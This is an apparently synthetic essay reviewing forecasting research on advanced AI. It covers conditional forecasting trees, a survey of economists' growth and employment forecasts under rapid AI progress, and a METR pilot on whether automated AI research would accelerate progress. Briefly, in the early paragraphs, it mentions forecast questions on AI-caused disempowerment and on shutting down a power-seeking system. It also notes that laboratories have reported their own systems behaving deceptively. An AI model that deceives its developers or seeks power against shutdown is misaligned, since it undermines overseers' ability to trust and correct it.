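All 13 interview questions in the ratings have deadlines in 2030 or later, so a question could have been settled by now only if the event it asks about had already happened. The institute posted four of them publicly: administrative disempowerment, deep learning revenue, the shutdown of a power-seeking system, and a million deaths with an ineffective response. In May 2026 all four were still open in Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a prediction market on the chance of extinction given each answer.

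That market had two traders. McCaslin and colleagues had worried that complicated questions would be less fun to forecast, and questions elsewhere also drew few people. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* stood at 7.9% with 16 forecasters in January 2025, while Manifold's market of the same name stood at 34% with five traders in December 2025. On Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?* (2024), 29 people gave a 40% chance in September 2025. The final question, about extinction, drew more forecasters. On the Metaculus version that lbiii (2024) posted, 76 people gave a 2% chance in October 2025, which is between the superforecasters' average and the experts'.

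The answer to one question the institute didn't post, about deceptive AI, may already be yes. The question can resolve yes if a top AI laboratory publicly reports by 2030 that one of its own state-of-the-art systems behaved deceptively. Laboratories have published such reports since the survey, so on a plain reading the condition has been met. In 2023 the superforecasters put the chance of a yes at 32% and expected it to multiply their estimates of extinction risk by 3.2 on average. The experts put the chance at 66% and expected almost no change in their estimates. Researchers could now ask both groups whether their estimates have changed as they predicted.

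The earliest deadline among the 75 questions is the end of 2026. The question with that deadline resolves yes if two of three things have happened: journals have published at least three review articles written solely by AI, at least three apps written solely by AI are in commercial use, and more than 70% of leading mechanical engineering researchers say they couldn't do their current work without AI. The question didn't reach the main survey, so we will learn little from its answer about how well the method works.

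### Conditional answers as a model of the world

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, uses the same kind of answers more broadly, as parameters, the adjustable numbers in a person's model of the world. Ruth and Karl, for example, each had a model with three parameters: the chance of the milestone, growth with it and growth without it.

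A fuller model has many indicators, each with indicators of its own. Someone builds it by repeatedly asking why they hold a belief and putting numbers on the answer. Another person can then look for the parameters on which the two differ, find an event they had never considered, or keep the model's structure and fill in their own probabilities. The essay argues that sharing models this way is useful because people find it much easier to correct a flawed model than to create one from scratch.

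To decide which indicators matter most, the essay uses mutual information, a measure of how far two events are from being independent:

I(U; C) = Σ P(u, c) log [P(u, c) / (P(u) × P(c))]

The sum covers the four combinations of yes and no for U and C. If the indicator and the outcome are independent, the probability of each combination is the product of the separate probabilities, so every logarithm is zero. If a person's forecasts are consistent, mutual information equals the value of information. The first indicator in the example above scores 0.064 bits on both measures.

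The two versions of the formula give different scores only when the forecasts are inconsistent. Molly's expert first put an event at 10%, then gave the indicator a 20% chance and put the event at 45% if the indicator occurred and 5% if it didn't, which implies 13% overall. The essay's version keeps the original 10% and counts the expert's change of mind as information from the indicator, which gives a score of 0.136 bits. Using 13% throughout gives 0.130.

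The essay's choice makes sense if thinking about that indicator improved the expert's forecast. But suppose the expert had said 13% for both branches only because he was in a gloomier mood than when he said 10%. The indicator would be irrelevant to the outcome but would still score 0.007 bits, more than the second indicator in the table. McCaslin and colleagues' survey avoids this problem by calculating the fourth number from the other three. The essay's published code also takes logarithms to base 10 but labels the results as bits, which makes every score about 3.3 times too small without affecting the ranking.

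Both measures need a rule against indicators that contain the final outcome. "Will AI cut the population below 5,000 by 2099?" would score close to 100% but be useless as an indicator. The essay excludes such questions, but milder overlaps are hard to avoid. An AI disaster that kills a million people is already part of the way to extinction, which may help explain why that indicator topped the superforecasters' list.

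Agrawal and her co-author tried the approach at Manifest, a forecasting conference, in 2023. Half the room proposed indicators for hard questions, such as the share of the world's married couples who will be same-sex in 2050, and the other half judged the indicators by forecasting. The judges also saw indicators from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, but didn't know which ones came from the model. On average, they found the model's indicators more informative. The test was very small, but language models have improved greatly since then, and they could save much of the work in a method that took more than 20 expert interviews.

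### When one person's tree doesn't fit another

The essay also suggests that one tree may not serve everyone, because people think in different basic concepts, which it calls primitives. In its example, Arjun thinks about how competent institutions are in general, while Bernice judges a government's effectiveness separately in each crisis. Two questions about how governments handle different crises are therefore nearly the same to Arjun, but Bernice sees them as unrelated and needs both.

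Ratings of single questions can't show this. Suppose Arjun and Bernice both give each question a score of 10%. Knowing both answers would give Arjun little more than 10% of what there is to learn, but it would give Bernice at least 20%. Asking about combinations, as McCaslin and colleagues did, would show the difference, but the work grows quickly because four indicators have 16 combinations and ten have 1,024.

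The study shows signs of the same problem. The superforecasters expected a world with no aligned AGI by 2070 to be slightly safer than average, while the experts expected it to be more dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters pictured a world with no AGI at all. The experts may have pictured one with unaligned AGI. If so, the two groups gave opposite answers because the question combined futures that they would have judged separately.

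Even colleagues who knew the experts well had trouble guessing which questions would matter to them. For questions due by 2030, those the colleagues ranked higher tended strongly to be the ones the experts rated lower. One question, about AI buying goods by itself, was drawn at random from those that both the colleagues and the superforecasters had ranked in the bottom half, yet the experts rated it second. With four or five experts per question, these results could be chance, but they could also mean that the filter removed questions the experts would have found more useful than the ones they saw.

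The essay's solution is for Arjun and Bernice to each build a tree, forecast on the other's, and discuss why their answers differ. They might find that they disagree about how likely an event is, how much it matters, or how closely two events are linked. This takes experts more effort than a shared survey, and the experts in McCaslin and colleagues' study were already much less willing to make forecasts than to be interviewed.

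## What do forecasters expect for growth and jobs if AI advances rapidly?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from Karger and colleagues, who surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. About half of the AI experts worked for AI companies, and the rest worked on AI policy. Everyone forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, unconditionally and under each of the three scenarios for AI progress. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5% unconditionally. The economists also expect the share of adults in the labour force to be about three percentage points lower by 2050. These are large changes, but some economic models give growth at least five times as fast once machines can do all the work that people do.

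### The three scenarios

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs labs, with human assistants, that quickly improve solar cells | Cuts years of research to months, weeks or days |
| Freelance software jobs | Does about half of those that take a person 8 hours | Does almost all that take up to 5 days | Does them at least as well as any human |
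| Customer service | Resolves most complaints, alongside staff | Could replace nearly all staff | Does the work at least as well as any human |
| Novels | Needs heavy human rewriting | Writes novels that publishers would release after normal editing | Writes prize-winning novels |
| Driving | Can't drive everywhere | Drives anywhere a person can | Is 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Home robots | Load a dishwasher slowly in some modern homes | Do it as fast as most people in any US home | Do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

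In the rapid scenario, one AI agent could write a novel, turn it into a film, negotiate the contracts and run the marketing. Other agents could run the publisher and the film studio as well as highly competent chief executives would. People would still be useful, but mostly for setting goals.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used, so AI that could do every paralegal's job would count towards rapid progress even if courts refused to accept its work.

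On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. The other groups' averages for rapid progress were between 13% and 18%.

### Growth and participation

The table gives each group's median forecasts. Participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, was 62.6% in January 2025. Growth had averaged 2.4% a year over the previous five years.

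| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth 2025–30, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth 2025–30, rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth 2045–50, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Growth 2045–50, rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation 2030, unconditional | 61.0% | 61.3% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Participation 2030, rapid | 59.3% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.2% |
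| Participation 2050, unconditional | 58.3% | 59.7% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation 2050, rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 58.0% |

In their abstract, Karger and colleagues give growth of about 4% after rapid progress, because they combine the economists with the AI experts there.

The economists' figures have precedents. The US economy grew by an average of about 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973, and it last grew by more than 3.5% a year over a decade in 1992–2001, as Karger and colleagues note in their summary. The population is growing more slowly now than it did after the war, so 3.5% growth today would raise output per person more than it did then. The annual labor force participation rate was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.

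An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, while one growing at 3.5% doubles in 20. The researchers calculate that the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 after rapid progress than in the economists' unconditional forecast. The survey had no growth questions about the years from 2030 to 2045, so the researchers assumed that the growth rate would follow a straight line between the forecasts before and after that gap. If growth instead reached 10% a year for ten of those years and then fell back, the economy would be about 85% larger by 2045 than the straight line implies. An economist who expected this could still have given the same two forecasts.

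The forecasts are also very uncertain. After rapid progress, economists' typical 80% range was 1% to 7% for annual growth in 2045–50 and 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation in 2050. A quarter of the AI experts expected far more growth than the median, with central forecasts of at least 10% a year for 2045–50.

People who expected fast growth also tended to expect fewer people to be working. About a quarter of economists thought rapid progress would bring growth of at least 5% a year as early as 2025–30. Their median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 46.6%, against 58% for the other economists. The gap was much wider among superforecasters, at 30% against 59%, though only ten of them were in the high-growth group. The overall median of about 55% therefore combines forecasts of a modest decline with forecasts that most adults will stop working.

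On other measures, economists expected rapid progress to go with moderate change by 2050:

| Economists' medians for 2050 | Unconditional | Rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 75% | 80% |
| Annual growth in total factor productivity | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 6% |
| Workers' share of output | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income, in 2023 dollars | $93,175 | $100,000 |

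AI experts were more pessimistic about work, with median forecasts of 8% for unemployment and 40% for workers' share of output after rapid AI progress. Superforecasters expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold about 75% of US wealth whether or not AI progressed rapidly. The richest tenth last held 80% in 1939.

### Where the 10 million lost jobs come from

Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 in the rapid scenario. The labour force participation rate was 62% in February 2026, and economists expected it to fall 7 points to 55% by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. If AI progressed slowly and so displaced few workers, they expected it to fall 2.8 points to 59.2%, which the researchers attribute to ageing and other trends. The researchers attribute the other 4.2 points of the rapid scenario's decline to AI. That is 11.3 million people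 out of a relevant population of about 270 million, which they round down to 10 million.

The result measures people outside the labour force, so it includes anyone who retires early because AI has made them rich and excludes people who have lost their jobs but are still looking for work. Economists also expected unemployment to be one percentage point higher after rapid progress than after slow progress. Including these additional unemployed people would raise the total to about 12 million.

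The estimate of lost jobs is also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the economists' median forecast in the rapid scenario runs from 50% to 59%. The same method would give about 25 million lost jobs if the true median were 50%, and about half a million if it were 59%. The researchers also warn that a world with rapid AI progress would differ from one with slow progress in ways other than AI.

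Governments might respond to job losses on this scale, so the survey also covered six policies. Economists expected a retraining programme to raise labour force participation in 2030 by 1 percentage point, or about 2.8 million people, if AI advances rapidly. Several doubted that retraining could keep up if AI were improving faster than people could learn new jobs. Economists expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower participation by 2 percentage points, whether or not AI advances rapidly.

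### A second panel

In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) ran a shorter version of the survey with 54 economists, 126 AI experts, 51 computer scientists, 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public. These respondents thought rapid progress was more likely than the first survey's respondents did, but the two groups mostly agreed about its effects.

| Medians after rapid progress | Growth 2045–50, first survey | Growth 2045–50, LEAP | Participation 2050, first survey | Participation 2050, LEAP |
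|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 4.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 6.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer scientists | not asked | 5.5% | not asked | 50.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 3.4% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| Public | 4.5% | 5.0% | 58.0% | 60.0% |

The computer scientists expected the biggest changes by 2030. Their median forecast for growth in 2025–30 after rapid progress was 5%, against 3% for LEAP's economists. The typical computer scientist also gave a 10% chance that growth in those years would exceed 8.4%, and a quarter of them put that threshold at 13.5% or higher. For 2045–50, the typical threshold was 9.8%, and a quarter put it at 15.9% or higher. A quarter also expected labor force participation to fall to 30% or lower by 2050.

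Computer scientists may know better than economists what rapid progress would make possible, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals or construction firms change. Their answers still show that the modest median forecasts depend partly on the forecasters' profession.

The two samples of economists gave closely matching answers, so the first result is less likely to be due to who happened to take part. The questions could still have biased the answers, because both groups were asked the same ones.

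### Why so little growth?

In their written explanations, economists most often attributed modest growth to slow and uneven adoption. One expected AI to spread faster than electricity did, but still thought that reorganising firms and dealing with regulation would rule out dramatic change within five years. Early gains may also be hard to see in the statistics. When a firm retrains its staff and redesigns its work around AI, national accounts record the costs but don't count the result as an asset, so measured productivity is low at first and recovers later.

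Others pointed to physical limits. Firms need chips, data centres and power stations to run much more AI, and robots for AI to do much physical work, all of which take years to build. An ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change could also slow growth even as AI speeds it up. A respondent who expects AI to add two percentage points to growth and these pressures to subtract one will forecast only one extra point.

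Some reasons concerned demand and measurement. One economist argued that if the gains from AI go mainly to the rich, ordinary households won't have enough money to buy everything firms could produce. The economist also noted that GDP leaves out many free uses of ChatGPT, and that cheaper medical diagnoses can lower the recorded value of medical services even as patients benefit.

Another respondent thought AI would raise growth most while firms were adopting it. If firms had finished adopting it by 2045, growth in 2045–50 could be fairly ordinary even though AI had already transformed the economy. Several respondents also expected AI to reach a similar level by 2050 in all three scenarios.

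One superforecaster and one economist entered −100% as their 10th percentile for growth in 2045–50, because they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Such extreme answers have almost no effect on a median. People with high growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh everything holding growth back. One of them still thought growth couldn't stay above about 20%, because of limits on resources, consumption and politics.

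### Models with much faster growth

Karger and colleagues compare their results with economic research that allows for much faster growth. In Anton Korinek's 2024 model of an economy with human-level AI, productivity grows by more than 18% a year, and wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. Tom Davidson's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* discusses growth of around 30% a year. An economy doubles in about four years at 18% annual growth and in under three at 30%.

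The most important assumption behind such growth is that machines can replace people throughout the economy. Today, workers receive about 55% of output and the owners of capital about 45%. In a standard model with those shares, doubling the machines but not the workers raises output by only about 37%, because each machine then has fewer people working with it. If machines can do all the work, doubling them doubles output, and the extra output can pay for still more machines.

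Even then, growth depends on how much machines cost. Suppose a fully automated economy spends 20% of its output on new machines each year, while 5% of its existing machines wear out. If all its machines together cost as much as one year's output, the number of machines and output both grow by 15% a year. If they cost three years' output, both grow by less than 2% a year. Respondents who wrote about power stations and chip factories were in effect saying that the machines would be expensive and slow to build.

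The models also depend on AI doing research, because better technology can make machines cheaper. If AI can automate both production and research, new ideas raise output, and some of that output pays for more AI systems to do research, which find more ideas. In some of the models that Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed in 2023, this loop makes growth keep accelerating. The rapid scenario includes AI that can do research on its own, so respondents who still forecast growth of 3% or 4% must expect something to weaken the loop, such as slow adoption or new ideas becoming harder to find.

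A third assumption is that AI speeds up every important kind of work. Suppose half of all spending goes on goods and services whose output AI increases by 20% a year, and the other half on things whose output grows by 1%. The economy then grows by 10.5% a year. But as the automated products become cheap, people may devote a smaller share of their spending to them. If that share falls to a tenth, growth falls to 2.9%. Several economists expected some sectors to keep growing slowly because they rely on human labour. Full automation removes this problem because it leaves no slow-growing sectors.

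The rapid scenario falls short of what the models assume. AI can meet the survey's cost condition even if it costs as much as a human professional, so a firm might save nothing by replacing its staff, although it could expand without recruiting more people. The economists didn't picture full automation, since they expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 and only 6% of those to be unemployed. They thought AI would assist with 62% of working hours by then.

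So an economist could accept Korinek's equations and still forecast 3.5% growth if she thought that firms would be far from full automation in 2050. Karger and colleagues didn't ask what growth would be if firms had automated all work. The answers would show whether economists reject the models or just doubt that their assumptions will hold. Researchers who take explosive growth seriously are also unsure that it will happen. In a review of the arguments, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance at about 50% by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

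The economists' forecasts are much closer to estimates for the AI of a few years ago. They expected total factor productivity to grow 1.4 percentage points faster in 2045–50 after rapid progress than after slow progress. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, based on the tasks that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, could do with the help of other software. It is strange that AI able to match the best human workers would add barely more than the top of that range. Aghion and Bunel may have been too optimistic about GPT-4, or the economists may have been too cautious about the effects of rapid progress.

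### Who answered

The researchers invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and only 147, about 3%, completed the survey. They then excluded 26 respondents who didn't meet the criteria for their group. People willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI may be unusually excited or unusually sceptical about it. Only two of the 69 economists came from the list of well-known economists, which included Nobel prize winners.

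The economists who took part were also younger than those invited, and more of them were European. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to people with long experience and to people in North America. This clearly changed some of the main figures, though the researchers describe the effect on their results as minimal. With rapid progress, the economists' median forecast for growth in 2045–50 fell from 4% to 3.5% after weighting, and their median for participation in 2050 fell from 58% to 55%.

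Weighting the responses affects the estimate of lost jobs. Before weighting, forecast labor force participation in 2050 was 2 points lower after rapid progress than in the unconditional forecast, or 5.4 million people. After weighting, the gap was 3.3 points, or 8.9 million people. Weighting therefore accounts for nearly 40% of the final gap, though the researchers point out that the change is small compared with the economists' uncertainty about participation. Weighting can't correct for differences that the researchers didn't measure, such as how much people already used AI.

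### Did the charts hold the forecasts down?

Respondents saw a chart of past values while making their forecasts. People often stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Someone who had just looked at decades of growth between 2% and 4% might have found 15% absurd, even in a world where AI could run companies. Karger and colleagues accept that anchoring may be one reason respondents' forecasts are lower than those of some people in the AI industry. They also suggest that their sample may be missing people with the most extreme views of what AI will be able to do.

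The charts can't fully explain the forecasts. The AI experts and economists saw the same growth chart, yet a quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of at least 10% for 2045–50. Economists also forecast labor force participation of 55%, although it hasn't fallen below 60% since the 1970s.

Past growth is also good evidence. Several economists pointed out that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10%, which they would have known without the charts shown to respondents. Superforecasters relied on historical trends more than on any other reason, as they would in most forecasts. But the rapid scenario has no precedent, so it is hard to say how much weight the past deserves. Researchers could measure the effect of the charts by hiding them from a random half of respondents.

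### Did people take the rapid scenario literally?

Some of the forecasts are hard to reconcile with the scenario, in which AI can compete with the best human workers in software, customer service, legal support and administration by 2030. Economists still expected business and analytical jobs to make up 20% of the labour force in 2050, almost the same as in 2025. They expected the share of industrial jobs to fall much more, from 13% to 8%. They also ranked occupations by how much employment would change between 2025 and 2030. The assumption of rapid progress made no statistically significant difference to which occupations they expected to grow.

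Slow adoption could explain the rankings, since AI would have little time to affect jobs by 2030. It is a weaker explanation for 2050, when firms would have had 20 years to use AI that cost no more than their staff. Superforecasters expected business and analytical jobs to fall to 16% of the labour force, which fits the scenario better.

Karger and colleagues reply that the written explanations show a broadly shared understanding of the scenarios. When respondents departed from the text, they most often imagined faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. This consistency is reassuring, but assuming slower robotics meant that some respondents were forecasting a milder scenario than the one they had read. Without capable robots, people would still do most physical work, which would hold back growth in the way the economists described.

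A reader of Karger and colleagues' summary made a related criticism, arguing that the economists treated AI as a way to make existing work more productive. The reader thought the larger change would come when firms no longer had to design their buildings, shifts and layers of management around human workers. A warehouse that only robots use, for example, needs no night shift and no supervisors. If the reader is right, the eventual gains could be much larger than the economists expect. But firms would have to rebuild their warehouses first, which is one of the main reasons economists gave for expecting the gains to come slowly.

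## How much faster do forecasters expect AI progress to be once AI can do AI research?

Slow adoption could hold back economic growth for years without slowing AI research, because AI companies can use their own systems as soon as they build them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a possible feedback loop in which more capable AI does more of the work of AI research, which increases the total research effort and leads to still more capable AI. The key question is whether this loop is strong enough to make progress accelerate even if the supply of computing power stays fixed. Researchers have been asking experts what outcome they expect since 2012.

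### What AI researchers expected between 2012 and 2023

Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions soon after that point. The median estimate was 10% within two years and 75% within 30 years.

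One group raised the 30-year figure considerably. Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence that the two researchers had organised or hosted, and the median among these 72 was 90%. The medians were 60% among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 55% among Greek AI researchers, and 50% among 29 of the world's most cited AI authors.

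A steady chance of about 5% a year would produce nearly the same overall figures, with 10% after two years and 79% after 30. If most respondents had expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself until it far exceeds human ability, they would have assigned much more of the probability to the first few years.

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), using a stricter milestone. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". They asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans after HLMI, and how likely global technological progress was to speed up dramatically. The research group AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI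 Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the later answers. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, but just under 300 answered each of these questions.

| Median answers | 2012–13 | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI far better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI far better than humans within 30 years | 75% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | not asked | 20% | 20% | 20% |
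| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | not asked | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The stricter milestone should have raised the figures, since AI that already beats people at every task has less far to go. Instead, the 30-year figure fell to 50%, the same figure the most cited authors had given earlier. The surveys' results therefore probably differ more because of who answered than because of how the milestone was defined.

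The researchers also thought explosive technological progress was more likely than AI vastly better than humans. These answers are compatible, because technology might advance very quickly if a company could run a million copies of a system only slightly better than its best engineer.

Another question presented the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median researcher in each of the three surveys gave this argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct. In 2016, 29% of respondents chose a higher range and 50% chose a lower one.

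The conditional medians hardly changed in seven years, though forecasts of when HLMI would arrive did. Between 2022 and 2023 alone, the year by which researchers as a group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. Whatever led them to expect HLMI sooner seems not to have changed what they expected to follow it. The medians may also have stayed stable because respondents were giving round numbers on a subject they had barely considered. In 2016, a third said they had thought only a little or very little about when HLMI might arrive.

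It is also unclear whether respondents pictured AI doing AI research. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave HLMI, meaning machines that do every task better than people, an even chance of arriving within 45 years. Other respondents, whom Grace and colleagues asked about particular jobs, thought machines would need much longer to be able to replace AI researchers. Their median estimates ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on the region where they had studied. But HLMI would, by definition, also do AI research better than people. Anyone who overlooked this while answering the conditional questions would have left out the main reason to expect explosive progress.

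### Defining a threefold acceleration

Nobody could score those forecasts, because the milestone has no date and people can disagree about what counts as "vastly better". METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to solve both problems in a pilot study that METR published in August 2025. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

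They measured progress in effective compute, which combines computing power and better algorithms in one number. The growth in effective compute between an earlier model and a later, stronger one is the factor by which developers would have had to multiply the earlier model's computing power to match the later one. This assumes the developers had only the algorithms of the earlier model's day and about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. If the later model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms needed only half as much for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

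It is hard to decide when two models perform equally well. Earlier research often used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but this misses much of the benefit of post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training, such as teaching it to reason through problems. No single benchmark can compare models of very different ability either. The pilot therefore relied on an imaginary panel of experts, who would use benchmarks and other tests to judge the models' relative economic value.

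The target was a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it grew by a factor of g each year in those six years, and by a factor of h each year in the new period, the target requires

h² ≥ g⁶, or h ≥ g³

For example, if effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year, rather than thirtyfold, to meet the target. Developers would have to make as much progress every four months as they previously made in a year.

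The deadline makes the target harder to meet, because the two-year period must begin by around the start of 2027. If progress stayed at its old pace in 2027, it would have to average five times that pace in 2028 to meet the target. A forecaster who was sure that automated research would triple the pace could still give the target a low probability if she didn't expect automation until 2030.

Davidson distinguishes beliefs about how soon AI will automate AI research from beliefs about whether progress will then accelerate. The pilot's conditional questions only partly separate the two, because they suppose that AI matches top researchers by 2027 but still require forecasters to judge whether the acceleration would come in time.

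### How likely the forecasters thought it was

The experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that post-training was the most likely source of faster progress, and that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up much. METR points out that even the current pace may need more investment than companies can sustain.

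Most of the speedup would therefore have to come from better algorithms. If computing power and algorithms contributed equally to progress between 2018 and 2024, and computing power kept growing at its old pace, algorithms would have to improve five times as fast for the overall pace of progress to triple.

The groups' forecasts were much closer when METR asked them to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects. The experts' median was then 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. METR concludes that seeing whether AI reaches this milestone would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

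The convergence came almost entirely from the superforecasters. A superforecaster who held both of the group's median views could give the milestone at most a 44% chance (0.08/0.18 = 0.44), so reaching it would be news to her. The experts' median barely changed. An expert who held both of the group's median views must think either that the milestone is almost certain or that acceleration is nearly as likely without it. The second view would be odd for anyone who expects automated research to drive the acceleration. But the median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth, so several experts could have changed their forecasts a lot without moving it.

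Even if AI could outdo human researchers at month-long projects, both groups still thought acceleration unlikely, giving about an 80% chance that progress would fall short of the target. The tight deadline may partly explain this. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and better AI researchers can't immediately supply more of it.

The groups disagreed again about a different milestone, in which a panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers. The pilot's own experts thought a threefold acceleration would then be more likely than not, while some of the superforecasters were much more sceptical. This milestone is closer to full automation than the month-long projects are, so the groups may agree about the effects of strong research assistants but disagree about those of a fully automated laboratory.

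### Why a high score on day-long tasks moved few people

Participants in the pilot also considered a scenario in which AI beat human performance on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day. Both groups agreed that they would learn little about acceleration from this.

Many participants already expected AI to achieve such scores by 2027, so assuming that it would couldn't change their other forecasts much. One described superhuman coding as "essentially the baseline scenario at this point". Their expectations about the benchmark were probably reasonable, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for RE-Bench in a separate survey was about right.

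Others doubted that the tasks were a good test of research ability. One participant, who thought a high score was at least 50% likely, pointed out that RE-Bench has a small, fixed set of tasks, so developers may train their models for the test, even unintentionally. The models could then score well without being able to do other research. Another participant thought that speeding up AI research a lot would require novelty and open-ended planning, which the benchmark hardly measures.

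METR takes the contrast as some evidence that AI's ability to automate research depends on how long a task it can manage. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the month-long projects were also more open-ended, and forecasters may have thought AI less likely to succeed at them. Asking forecasters about month-long projects with clear instructions and day-long projects without them would help separate these explanations.

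### From faster progress to extreme events

Participants in the pilot then estimated the chances of four extreme events, such as a Covid-scale disaster or a sudden doubling of world energy use, which METR used as rough signs of extremely fast growth or severe instability. Without assuming any acceleration, the superforecasters gave each event a median chance below 0.5%, while the experts' median for each was above 18%.

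Both groups gave much higher forecasts when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but their estimates rose by similar proportions, so the gap remained. If both groups had tripled their estimates, for example, the experts' figure would have risen from 18% to 54% and the other group's from 0.4% to 1.2%. The experts' figure would still have been 45 times as high, and the difference would have grown from about 18 percentage points to about 53.

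The experts gave even the least likely event nearly the same chance as the threefold acceleration. Someone who held both views would have to think that the acceleration would almost always lead to such events, or that the events could easily happen without it.

In their written reasons, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist, and expected it to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration implied AGI. The definition of effective compute doesn't settle the question. Six years of progress in two would be an enormous advance, but someone who thinks current systems are still far from AGI could expect it not to be enough.

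Different readings of the condition can't explain the whole gap, because the superforecasters also doubted that AGI would cause such events. They expected technical and physical barriers to get in the way and people to intervene. An intermediate question about how likely AGI would be after a threefold acceleration would have shown how much of the gap came from each source. Researchers could then have asked everyone to forecast the same events assuming AGI existed.

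The choice of events also limits what we can infer from the superforecasters' low probabilities. METR wanted indicators that would be hard to mistake for ordinary change, such as world energy use doubling in a year. For that to happen, people would have to build or greatly expand power stations, fuel supplies and the machines that use them. An economy growing at 30% a year would be transformed within a decade, but its energy use could also grow by 30% a year without coming close to doubling in any single year. Someone who expects such explosive growth could therefore still give the energy question a probability near zero.

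### Eighteen people

METR calls its results only suggestive, and some of the medians fragile, because participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. Even if the eight experts had been a random sample of a larger profession, there would be about a 7% chance that the profession's true median lay outside the range from their second-lowest answer to their second-highest. When answers differ that much, this range can include almost every position in the debate.

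METR invited people who had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI progress, so the forecasters weren't a random sample either. All eight had some experience forecasting AI trends. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant field, and three more had done machine learning research. People who choose to forecast AI progress may expect more from it than other AI researchers do, so we can't infer from the pilot how the thousands of researchers in the AI Impacts surveys would have answered its questions.

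METR wanted to study the source of the disagreement before running a larger survey. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked its much larger LEAP panel about AI research between November and December 2025. The results highlighted in its report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, are unconditional forecasts of things that might change if AI took over more research work, so they can't replace the pilot's conditional forecasts.

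Some of them do bear on its assumptions. The median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, or about 17% a year. That fits the pilot participants' view that physical computing power was unlikely to drive a sudden acceleration, although newer chips can do more with the same electricity. The median expert gave only a 5% chance that three companies with no more than five employees would each be worth at least $10 billion by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance by the end of 2032.

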